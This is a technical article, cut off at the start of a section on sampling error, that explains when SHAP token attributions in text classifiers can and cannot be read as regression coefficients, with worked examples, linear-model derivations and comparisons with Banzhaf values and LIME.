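# Reading SHAP token attributions as regression-like effects in text classifiers

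## What a token attribution is and what a regression coefficient is

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Many people now apply it to text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. SHAP gives each token in a text (a word or a piece of a word) a number called its attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a baseline, a stand-in text that carries none of the tokens' information.

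Users mostly see these numbers in plots. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists heat maps, which colour each token by its attribution, and force plots, which show each token pushing the output up or down. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, sketch a force plot for a sentiment classifier and the sentence "Sorry! I wish that went better". The plot starts at 0.5, the model's average prediction, and the words' contributions lower the output to 0.29.

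SHAP token attributions look like a regression table, with one signed number per input and a total that gives the prediction. Papers in several fields make this comparison. *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting* (2023) describes Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, as "roughly analogous to the coefficients in a linear regression". *Predicting the mechanical performance of industrial waste incorporated sustainable concrete* (2025) says they "function as the coefficients" of a linear formula. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) presents them as the coefficients of a small linear model for each individual case. A user who sees +0.5 on the word "good" might therefore understandably conclude that the word raises the output by 0.5. Whether that is true depends on what attributions and coefficients measure.

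### Regression coefficients

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

The coefficient $b_j$ is the change in the prediction when $x_j$ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a model of monthly rents has a coefficient of 12 on floor area in square metres. One more square metre then adds 12 to the predicted rent, whatever the flat's size or district. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (2022) uses Shapley values to represent the size of effects, and notes that Shapley values, unlike a regression coefficient, need not be constant and can depend on the other variables.

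A regression on text usually represents each token with a presence indicator, a variable that is 1 when the token is in the text and 0 when it is absent. A one-unit increase is then the change from absent to present, and the coefficient on "good" is the amount by which the output changes when "good" appears and the rest of the text stays the same.

### Scores, probabilities and log-odds

The output can be any of several quantities. A classifier first computes a raw class score for each class, a number with no upper or lower limit that many papers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

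$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The denominator depends on every class's score, so a token can change the probability of one class by changing the score of another. A probability $p$ can also be expressed as log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which compare one class with all the others combined. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5 and have no limit in either direction. The first class in the example has log-odds of 2.

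An attribution is in the units of the output the user chose to explain, and that choice varies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the raw class score for problems with several classes. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026), a study of financial text, explains class probabilities, one class at a time. The same word in the same text therefore has a separate attribution for each class on each scale.

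### Coalitions and the value function

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, which studies how players divide a payoff they earn together. The tokens are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A coalition is a subset of the tokens that stays in the text while the rest count as absent. A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one and the full text. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the tokens in coalition $S$ are present.

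Most classifiers cannot process a text with missing words, so removed words must be replaced with filler, called the baseline. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, follow common practice in using the padding symbol that language models use to lengthen short inputs. Chen and Guo choose neutral wording by hand. In a sentence about "strong earnings", they delete "strong" and replace "earnings" with "financial statement". The output for the empty coalition, $v(\varnothing)$, is the base value to which the attributions are added. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, since two reasonable fillers can produce different attributions.

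### The Shapley value

Start from the empty coalition and let the tokens arrive one at a time in some order. Each keeps its own place in the sentence; only the moment of arrival varies. When token $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the token's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of the token's marginal contributions over all $n!$ possible orders:

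$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\left[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ is the set of tokens that arrive before $i$ in order $O$. Many orders put the same tokens ahead of $i$. For a given coalition $S$ there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the tokens before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. Collecting equal terms gives a sum over coalitions instead of orders. Write $N$ for the full set of tokens and $\alpha(s)$ for the share of orders in which the tokens of one given coalition of size $s$, and no others, arrive before $i$:

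$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} \alpha(|S|)\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right], \qquad \alpha(s) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

Four properties single this rule out, in the sense that no other rule has all of them:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the output on the full text minus the base value.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make equal marginal contributions to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions.
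- Dummy: a token that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Going through every coalition of tokens can reveal effects that are missed by deleting each token from the full text and watching the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If only one value is hidden, the result is still 1, so hiding each value in turn gives both zero credit. With both hidden, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4, because three of the four possible pairs give 1. Revealing either value raises that chance to 1, so the value revealed first contributes 1/4 and the second contributes 0. Averaged over the two orders, each value gets 1/8,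 and together they account for the rise from 3/4 to 1.

### A worked example: "not good"

Take the two-token text "not good" and a model that computes a positivity score, higher for more favourable texts. The numbers are invented. With no tokens present the score is 0, with "not" alone it is −0.5, with "good" alone it is 2, and for the full text it is −1.5:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0,\quad v(\text{not}) = -0.5,\quad v(\text{good}) = 2,\quad v(\text{not good}) = -1.5$$

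Two tokens can arrive in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 | −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | (−0.5 − 3.5) / 2 = −2 | (−1 + 2) / 2 = +0.5 |

The attributions are −2 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". They sum to −1.5, which is the score of the full text minus the base value of 0, as the efficiency property requires.

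Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive the Shapley value in another way, which makes it easier to see where the +0.5 comes from. Alone, "good" is worth 2 and "not" is worth −0.5, so if the two words acted separately the text would score 1.5, but it scores −1.5. The difference of −3 is the interaction, the part of the output that depends on the two tokens jointly. The Shapley value divides it equally between them, which gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 for "not". The attribution of "good" therefore includes half of the effect of negation and matches neither of the word's actual contributions, which were −1 and +2.

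Chen and Guo's attribution calculation for a real classifier has the same form. For "strong" in "The company reported strong earnings", they measure how much the word changes the output next to "earnings" and next to the neutral "financial statement", then average the two changes.

### How SHAP came to text

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, so that players could judge what the prospect of playing a game is worth to them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his axioms were meant to define a player's expected pay-off in a cooperative game, and none of them concerns prediction.

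Shapley values reached statistics through regression. In 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin used them to measure the importance of correlated inputs to a linear model, which required retraining the model for every subset of inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the method to classifiers of any type. Instead of retraining, they filled in random values for the hidden inputs, and they sampled some of the input orders rather than going through all of them. They wrote that a positive contribution works towards a higher output and that a larger contribution means a larger influence, which is close to how people read a regression coefficient.

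Lundberg and Lee first set out their own version in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). In the 2017 paper they observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a formula of one shape:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \phi_1z'_1 + \dots + \phi_Mz'_M$$

Each $z'_i$ indicates whether a feature is present, $\phi_0$ is the base value, and Lundberg and Lee write that methods of this class "attribute an effect" $\phi_i$ to each feature. They proved that only the Shapley values give a formula of this form that equals the model's output on the full input, gives missing features no effect, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also found a weighted linear regression that returns the Shapley values. Reading $\phi_i$ as a coefficient has a real basis, since it multiplies $z'_i$ as a regression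 coefficient would. But the first condition requires the formula to match the model only on the full input, not when some tokens are missing.

Mosca and colleagues counted about 6,900 papers citing the 2017 SHAP article by May 2022, and they reviewed 41 methods based on SHAP or on Shapley values. Some of these methods are for text. PartitionSHAP groups tokens into a hierarchy and attributes the output to the groups, while HEDGE splits a text into phrases and then words, cutting where the interaction is weakest. Mosca and colleagues consider single-word effects an oversimplification for text, because words interact strongly and take much of their meaning from context. Critics have since published a series of cases in which SHAP scores mislead, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) concedes that SHAP's popularity keeps growing.

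The attributions a user sees are usually estimates, because running the model $2^n$ times is practical only for the shortest texts. To test how reliable these estimates are, Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, the estimator based on Lundberg and Lee's regression, on 500 restaurant reviews with five different random seeds. With 200 sampled coalitions per review, the token rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.16. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes. More sampling reduces this noise but doesn't change what an exact Shapley value means.

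### What the coefficient reading has to deliver

A reader learns three things from a regression coefficient, and a token attribution can be read as a regression coefficient only if it provides all three.

The sign of an attribution gives a direction. If "good" has a positive attribution, adding the word to the text should raise the output and removing it should lower it.

If a token attribution is read as a regression coefficient, its size is the change in the output per unit of input. An attribution of +0.5 should then mean that changing the token from absent to present raises the output by 0.5 on the scale the user chose.

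A linear regression coefficient describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, and it is the same whatever their values are. If token attributions worked this way, a word's attribution of 0.5 would stay the same when its neighbours changed. Chen and Guo computed Shapley values for FinBERT, a language model trained to rate the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. In a sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter", the attribution of "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34 when they changed only "strong" to "stable". According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), such shifts cannot happen if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of functions that each depend on only one feature.

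## Linear text models, where the attribution follows from the coefficient

A linear model has no interactions, so the problem that arose with "not good" cannot occur. Take a text classifier with one feature $x_i$ for every word in its vocabulary:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

The feature can be a presence indicator, a word count or some other weight. The players are now all the words in the vocabulary, including those absent from the text.

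Suppose that a feature outside the coalition takes its value from a randomly chosen text in a reference corpus, whatever the values of the features in the coalition. Write $E[x_i]$ for the feature's average in that corpus. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the value function is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j E[x_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins the coalition, a single term changes: $\beta_i E[x_i]$ becomes $\beta_i x_i$. The marginal contribution is therefore

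$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i (x_i - E[x_i])$$

The coalition $S$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Feature $i$ makes the same contribution in every order of arrival, and the average of equal numbers is that number:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - E[x_i])$$

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove this for statistically independent features in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the same formula holds for dependent features if the replacement values are chosen without regard to the dependence, as they are above.

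The attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline. For a presence indicator that equals 1 in a share $p$ of the corpus, it is $\beta_i(1-p)$ when the word is present and $-\beta_i p$ when it is absent. The difference between these two attributions is always $\beta_i$, but the attribution itself equals the coefficient only when the word is present and $p$ is 0, meaning that the baseline never contains the word.

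Two words with the same coefficient can get different attributions in the same text because the rarer word is further from its average. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a breach of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They argue that if the aim is to explain why an output differs from the average output, a value further from its own average should count for more.

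### The IMDB example

*Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, an example in the SHAP library's documentation, applies the formula to IMDB film reviews. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the attributions are in log-odds too. The features are TF-IDF values, which rise with a word's frequency in a review and fall with the number of reviews that contain it. The model classifies 85% of 5,000 test reviews correctly.

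The first review in the example praises the film *Twelve Monkeys*. The absence of the word "bad", shown as "bad=0", is one of the features with a visible effect on the review's score. According to the documentation, absent words are often just as important as those in the text.

A small calculation with invented coefficients and presence indicators shows how this happens. Positive numbers favour a positive review.

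| Word | Coefficient | Share of reviews with the word | Attribution if present | Attribution if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | −1.2 | 25% | −1.2 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.9 | −1.2 × (0 − 0.25) = +0.3 |
| "masterpiece" | +1.5 | 2% | 1.5 × (1 − 0.02) = +1.47 | 1.5 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.03 |

A review without "bad" gets +0.3 for that word because the average review contains some "bad" and this one contains none. Reading +0.3 as the word's effect gets the sign wrong, since adding "bad" would change its contribution from +0.3 to −0.9, lowering the log-odds by 1.2. For "masterpiece", reading the attribution as the coefficient is nearly right when the word appears, because it is so rare that its baseline is close to 0.

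With TF-IDF values, even a word that is present can get an attribution with the opposite sign from its coefficient. Suppose "good" has a coefficient of 3 and an average value of 0.04 over all reviews. In a long review that uses it once, its value might be 0.02. The attribution is then 3 × (0.02 − 0.04) = −0.06, which is negative because the word's value in this review is below its average.

*From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) also explains a linear classifier of IMDB reviews, but it equates the SHAP values with the TF-IDF value times the coefficient, $\beta_i x_i$. This is correct if the baseline is an empty review, where every feature is 0. Absent words then get zero, and "good" in the long review gets +0.06 instead of −0.06. If the baseline is a corpus average, the shortcut leaves out $\beta_i E[x_i]$. The omitted amount is the same in every review, 0.12 for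 "good", so the shortcut doesn't affect comparisons of one word across reviews, but it may distort comparisons between words within a review.

The direction of the scale also needs checking. According to one sentence in SHAP's example, higher values indicate a negative review, but according to the next, features that raise the score indicate a positive one. The second is right, because the code labels positive reviews "True" and the model outputs the log-odds of "True".

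### Additive models without a slope

The derivation used only the fact that each feature has its own term in the sum. The term need not be a straight line. For an additive model

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

the same steps give

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(x_i)]$$

The attribution is the feature's own function, shifted so that its average over the corpus is zero. Suppose the feature counts occurrences of "good", and the model adds 0 for none, 0.8 for one and 1.0 for two. If 50% of reviews have none, 30% have one and 20% have two, the average is 0.44, and the attributions are −0.44, +0.36 and +0.56. The first "good" adds 0.8 and the second adds 0.2, so no single slope describes both steps. You also can't determine either step from one review's attribution.

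*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a sharper case, with the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and a single input that has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. The curve peaks at $x = 1$, so moving $x$ in either direction lowers the output, even though the attribution is positive.

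This difficulty does not arise with presence indicators, because a feature with two values has only one possible step, $g_i(1) - g_i(0)$, which serves as its coefficient. An additive model of word presence is therefore always linear.

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values fit additive models well, but they contrast these with a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the output is zero on average whenever any input is missing. Every feature then gets an equal share of the final output, whatever its own value.

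### Correlated words

Words in real texts are far from independent. A review that contains "Monty" probably contains "Python" as well. The derivation ignored this by filling in absent features without looking at the present ones. This rule is the interventional value function, also called marginal:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

Here $x_S$ are the values of the features in the coalition, and $X_{\bar{S}}$ are random values for the rest. The alternative is the conditional value function, which Chen and colleagues call observational. It averages the output only over texts that match the coalition:

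$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

In an example adapted from Janzing and colleagues, with words in place of their abstract variables, half of all texts contain both "Monty" and "Python", and the other half contain neither. The model's output is 1 if "Monty" is present and 0 otherwise, so "Python" has a coefficient of 0. For a text with both words, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for "Monty" and 0 for "Python".

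Under the conditional value function, the presence of "Python" implies that "Monty" is present too. Adding "Python" first therefore raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing. "Python" and "Monty" each get an attribution of 0.25, half the total, even though the model never uses "Python".

Correlation also makes a word's conditional attribution depend on the rest of the text, even in a linear model. Chen and colleagues use a model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 and three normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For an input of (1, 1, 1), the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Changing the third input from 1 to −1 then raises the second feature's attribution from 2.4 to 4, although its own value and coefficient stay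 the same. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same contrast for normally distributed features in general: when the features are independent, only a feature's own distance from its mean matters.

Dependence between words often runs in one direction. "Francisco" nearly guarantees "San", but "San" can also precede "Diego". *RelShap* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which the first feature determines the second but not the reverse. Accounting for this dependence moves exactly half of the second feature's attribution to the first, so the first feature's attribution then includes part of the second's coefficient.

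### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the two value functions goes back to the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but estimated them with unconditional averages, which they justified by assuming independent features.

Janzing and colleagues think SHAP was right to estimate attributions with interventional averages but wrong to define them with conditional ones. A model's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world, and setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. Interventional averages describe that operation. With conditional averages, a feature can receive a non-zero attribution even if the model doesn't use it.

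Aas and colleagues take the opposite view. They consider the independence assumption an error that "may give very wrong explanations", even when the model is linear, and they developed ways to estimate the conditional averages.

Both groups ran experiments, and each found its own approach more accurate. Janzing and colleagues measured errors against $\beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the interventional attribution. Aas and colleagues used conditional attributions as the "true" values in their simulations, and found ordinary KernelSHAP less accurate than their approach in a three-feature linear model once the correlations exceeded 0.05. Because each group measured accuracy against the kind of attribution it favored, the experiments cannot show which kind is better.

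For Chen and colleagues, the choice depends on whether the attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their example for the first is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They fitted a logistic regression to loan records, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its interventional attribution, but that change is still the one an applicant would care about.

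Their case for conditional attributions uses real gene-activity measurements and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few from a group of correlated features. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. This evidence is stronger because the right answer did not depend on either value function. But an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with interventional attributions. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

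Conditional attributions can also help detect bias. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a linear model of mortality, and it still received a conditional attribution because it was correlated with the other features. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model uses a sensitive feature through proxies.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional averages a catch-22. Interventional averages combine values that never occur together, so they depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. This matters little for a linear model, because only the average of each feature enters the formula. Conditional averages require a model of how all the features depend on one another. With them, adding an exact duplicate of one feature can also change the attributions of the others, even though the predictions stay the same. In a text model,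 the attribution of a third word could therefore depend on whether "Monty Python" counts as one feature or two.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. It notes that "interventional" in this debate refers only to the algorithm's inputs, and proposes attributions that also use known real-world causal relations between features. It is hard to say what those relations would be for words in a review.

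The choice between conditional and interventional attributions is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while SHAP's example uses the formula for independent features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when features are independent. For reading attributions as regression effects, though, the interventional version is fairly clearly the better choice, because only it keeps each word's coefficient separate from those of its neighbours.

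### Standard errors and claims about the data

Statisticians usually report each regression coefficient with a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to another. If the regression's assumptions hold, the coefficient estimates a property of the process that produced the data, such as the difference in log-odds between reviews with and without "bad" that are otherwise alike.

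A SHAP attribution comes with no measure of uncertainty. The calculation takes the fitted model as given, so it treats a coefficient of −1.2 as exact whether the model learned it from 20,000 reviews or from 200. In a linear model, one can calculate the attribution's uncertainty by hand from that of the coefficient. If the coefficient on "bad" has a standard error of 0.4 and the word's corpus average is known to be 0.25, the attribution of +0.3 for its absence has a standard error of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The variation that Yang and colleagues found between random seeds comes instead from sampling coalitions, which the linear formula does not require.

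Some coefficients also lack a usable standard error. The IMDB model's penalty pulls its coefficients towards zero, so the textbook standard error formulas do not apply to it directly. For conditional attributions, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a dedicated estimator with its own theorems, but it assumes continuous features, which excludes presence indicators.

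Claims about the data need further assumptions. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attributions describe associations, and they are causal only under conditions on how the data arose, which studies rarely state. For example, if "waste" and "time" usually appear together in negative reviews, one classifier may put its weight on "waste" and another on "time", and the two may be equally accurate. The interventional attributions will describe each classifier correctly but differ on which word matters.

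## Shapley values as the slopes of a regression on masked texts

A neural text classifier has no coefficient for each word, so the formula for linear models does not apply to it. But we can fit a linear regression to the outputs of any classifier, and one such regression has slopes that exactly equal the Shapley values.

The data for this regression come from a single text. Mask its $n$ tokens in all $2^n$ possible ways and run the classifier on every version. Each masked text supplies one row of data, with the presence indicators as inputs and the classifier's output $v(S)$ as the outcome. The regression approximates that output by

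$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

and chooses the slopes $\beta_i$ that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\,[v(S)-u(S)]^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens kept, and $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of masked texts that keep $s$ tokens. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text. Lundberg and Lee give both texts infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the classifier exactly on them. The intercept $\beta_0$ must then equal the base value, and the slopes must add up to the output on the full text minus the base value.

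Lundberg and Lee call these weights the Shapley kernel, which gives KernelSHAP its name. They found while preparing their paper that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) credits the regression to Charnes and colleagues (1988).

The weights are largest for texts with almost nothing masked or almost everything masked. In a ten-token text, each version that keeps one token has a weight of 1/10, and each version that keeps five has a weight of 1/700. This is partly because unmasking the tokens one at a time in random order produces one version of each size. There are only 10 versions with one token but 252 with five, so each one-token version comes up far more often than each five-token version.

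### Solving "not good" by hand

With two tokens, only the two single-token texts enter the sum, each with weight 1/2. The base value is 0, so the intercept is 0, and the exact fit on the full text requires $\beta_{not} + \beta_{good} = -1.5$. The quantity to minimize is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5 - \beta_{not})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - \beta_{good})^2$$

Replacing $\beta_{not}$ with $-1.5 - \beta_{good}$ gives

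$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_{good} + 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_{good} - 2)^2$$

This is smallest when the slope for "good" is halfway between the word's two marginal contributions, −1 and 2. The slopes are therefore +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", the same as the averages over arrival orders.

The regression fits the partly masked texts poorly. For "good" alone, it predicts 0.5, but the classifier outputs 2. For "not" alone, it predicts −2, but the classifier outputs −0.5. Both residuals are 1.5.

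### Where the residuals come from

In an ordinary regression, the residuals contain noise and the effects of unmeasured variables. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same text has no noise, and the presence indicators record every difference between the masked texts, so the residuals in this regression come entirely from interactions between tokens.

To see how interactions enter the slopes, split the value function into one term for every group of tokens $T$:

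$$m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For a single token this is its output alone minus the base value. For a larger group it is a joint term, the part of the output that appears only when all of the group's tokens are present, such as the −3 in "not good". A joint term takes effect when the last of its tokens arrives, and each of the tokens is last in an equal share of the orders. Averaging over orders therefore divides every joint term equally:

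$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

Two tokens take half each, as in "not good", three take a third each, and so on.

A third word makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose the text is "not very good" and the classifier gives the invented scores below.

| Tokens kept | Classifier's score | Regression's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
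| "very" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| "not very" | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| "very good" | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| "not very good" | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The joint terms are −3 for "not" and "good", +1 for "very" and "good", 0 for "not" and "very", and −1.5 for all three words together. The slopes of "not" and "good" are −2.5 and +0.5. The slope of "very" is half of +1 plus a third of −1.5, which is 0. The classifier still responds to "very", which adds 1 to the score of "good" and subtracts 0.5 from the score of "not good".

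*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same cancellation can hide discrimination. Its invented admissions model uses only gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, and admits applicants whose score $g + d - 2gd$ is above 0. An applicant with $g = 1$ and $d = 1$ scores 0 and is rejected. If both features average zero, both attributions are also 0, even though a male applicant ($g = -1$) to the same department would score 2 and be admitted.

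### Reporting what the slopes leave out

The slopes alone do not show how large the residuals are. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues compare the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the point where every input is 1. With independent inputs that average zero, all three features get an attribution of 1 in both models, even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact only in the second.

Their remedy is to report a Shapley residual for each feature, which here is a token. The coalitions can be pictured as the corners of a cube with one dimension per token, where moving along an edge adds one token. For a given token, each edge that adds it is assigned its marginal contribution there, and every other edge is assigned zero. The method then finds the value function whose changes along the edges come closest to these numbers. This function's increase from the empty coalition to the full one is the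 token's Shapley value, and the differences that remain on the edges are its Shapley residual. Each token therefore has a set of residuals, unlike in the KernelSHAP regression, which has one residual for each masked text.

A token's Shapley residual is zero only if the token contributes the same amount to every coalition. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual is zero for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$ or $x_3$. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to zero, so these two features interact only with each other. In "not good", the residual of "good" has magnitude 0.75 on each of the four edges, and the residual of "not" is its negative.

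In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) report the interactions themselves, using $n$-Shapley values with an adjustable order. Order 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values, order 2 adds a number for every pair of features, and the highest order lists every joint term. For "not very good", the order-3 explanation would consist of the joint terms given above, plus −0.5 for "not", 0 for "very" and 2 for "good".

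The amount of interaction varied widely in Bordt and von Luxburg's tests on tabular data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied on interactions among many features. A nearest-neighbour classifier also had strong interactions, although it tended to be less accurate than a purely additive model. Long texts would be much harder to analyze this way. Bordt and von Luxburg ran their models on every subset of a small number of features, and they could still only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it precisely. A 200-token review has 19,900 pairs of tokens, in addition to all the larger groups.

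### Other weights give other slopes

The Shapley kernel is one of many possible weightings. If every masked text counts equally and the regression need not match the model's output exactly on any of them, the slopes are Banzhaf values, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves. A token's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions over all coalitions. Liu, Witter and colleagues note that many people find this more intuitive than the Shapley weighting, and that Banzhaf values tend to be more robust. However, Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the output.

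LIME, another widely used explanation method, removes words from a text at random, runs the classifier on the resulting texts and fits a linear model, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. *LimeOut* (2020) illustrates these steps with an Amazon review that a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.68. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weights heuristically and that the slopes are not Shapley values. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) nevertheless derives a formula for the slopes when the number of samples is large, and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

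The table compares these ideas on "not very good". The last row is an extreme case of LIME's heavier weighting of nearby texts. Its regression uses only the full text and the three versions that each lack one word, so each slope is that word's deletion effect.

| Texts in the regression | "not" | "very" | "good" | Prediction for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, Shapley kernel | −2.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −2 |
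| All, equal weights (Banzhaf) | −2.375 | +0.125 | +0.625 | −0.75 |
| Full text and single deletions | −5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the regression slope for "very" can be positive, zero or negative, and the slope for "good" changes sign. Calling an attribution a slope therefore means little unless one also knows which texts the regression used and how it weighted them. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values, unlike LIME, do not approximate the model near the input. The Shapley kernel gives a text with one token left as much weight as a text with one token missing.

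*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) lists further weightings that do keep the slopes adding up to the output. In one, a coalition's weight doubles with each extra feature.

### The slope as an average derivative

Calculus gives another description of the Shapley value as a slope. In 1972 Guillermo Owen extended the value function from whole tokens to probabilities. Suppose each token $i$ is present with probability $x_i$, independently of the others, and let $F(x)$ be the expected output. For "not very good", the joint terms give

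$$F = -0.5x_{not} + 2x_{good} - 3x_{not}x_{good} + x_{very}x_{good} - 1.5x_{not}x_{very}x_{good}$$

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_{good}$ is the expected contribution of "good". If all the probabilities equal $t$, that derivative is $2 - 2t - 1.5t^2$. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of this derivative as $t$ goes from 0 (the empty text) to 1 (the full text). Here the average is $2 - 1 - 0.5 = +0.5$.

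The same curve also gives the other slopes of "good". At $t = 0.5$ every coalition is equally likely, and the derivative is the Banzhaf value, +0.625. At $t = 1$ the other words are certain to be present, and the derivative is the deletion effect, −1.5. The curve crosses zero at $t = 2/3$, so the attribution of +0.5 averages over a range where "good" raises the expected score and a range where it lowers it.

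### Sampling error

A 30-token sentence has more than a billion masked versions, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of them. The estimated slopes then depend on which masked versions are in the sample.

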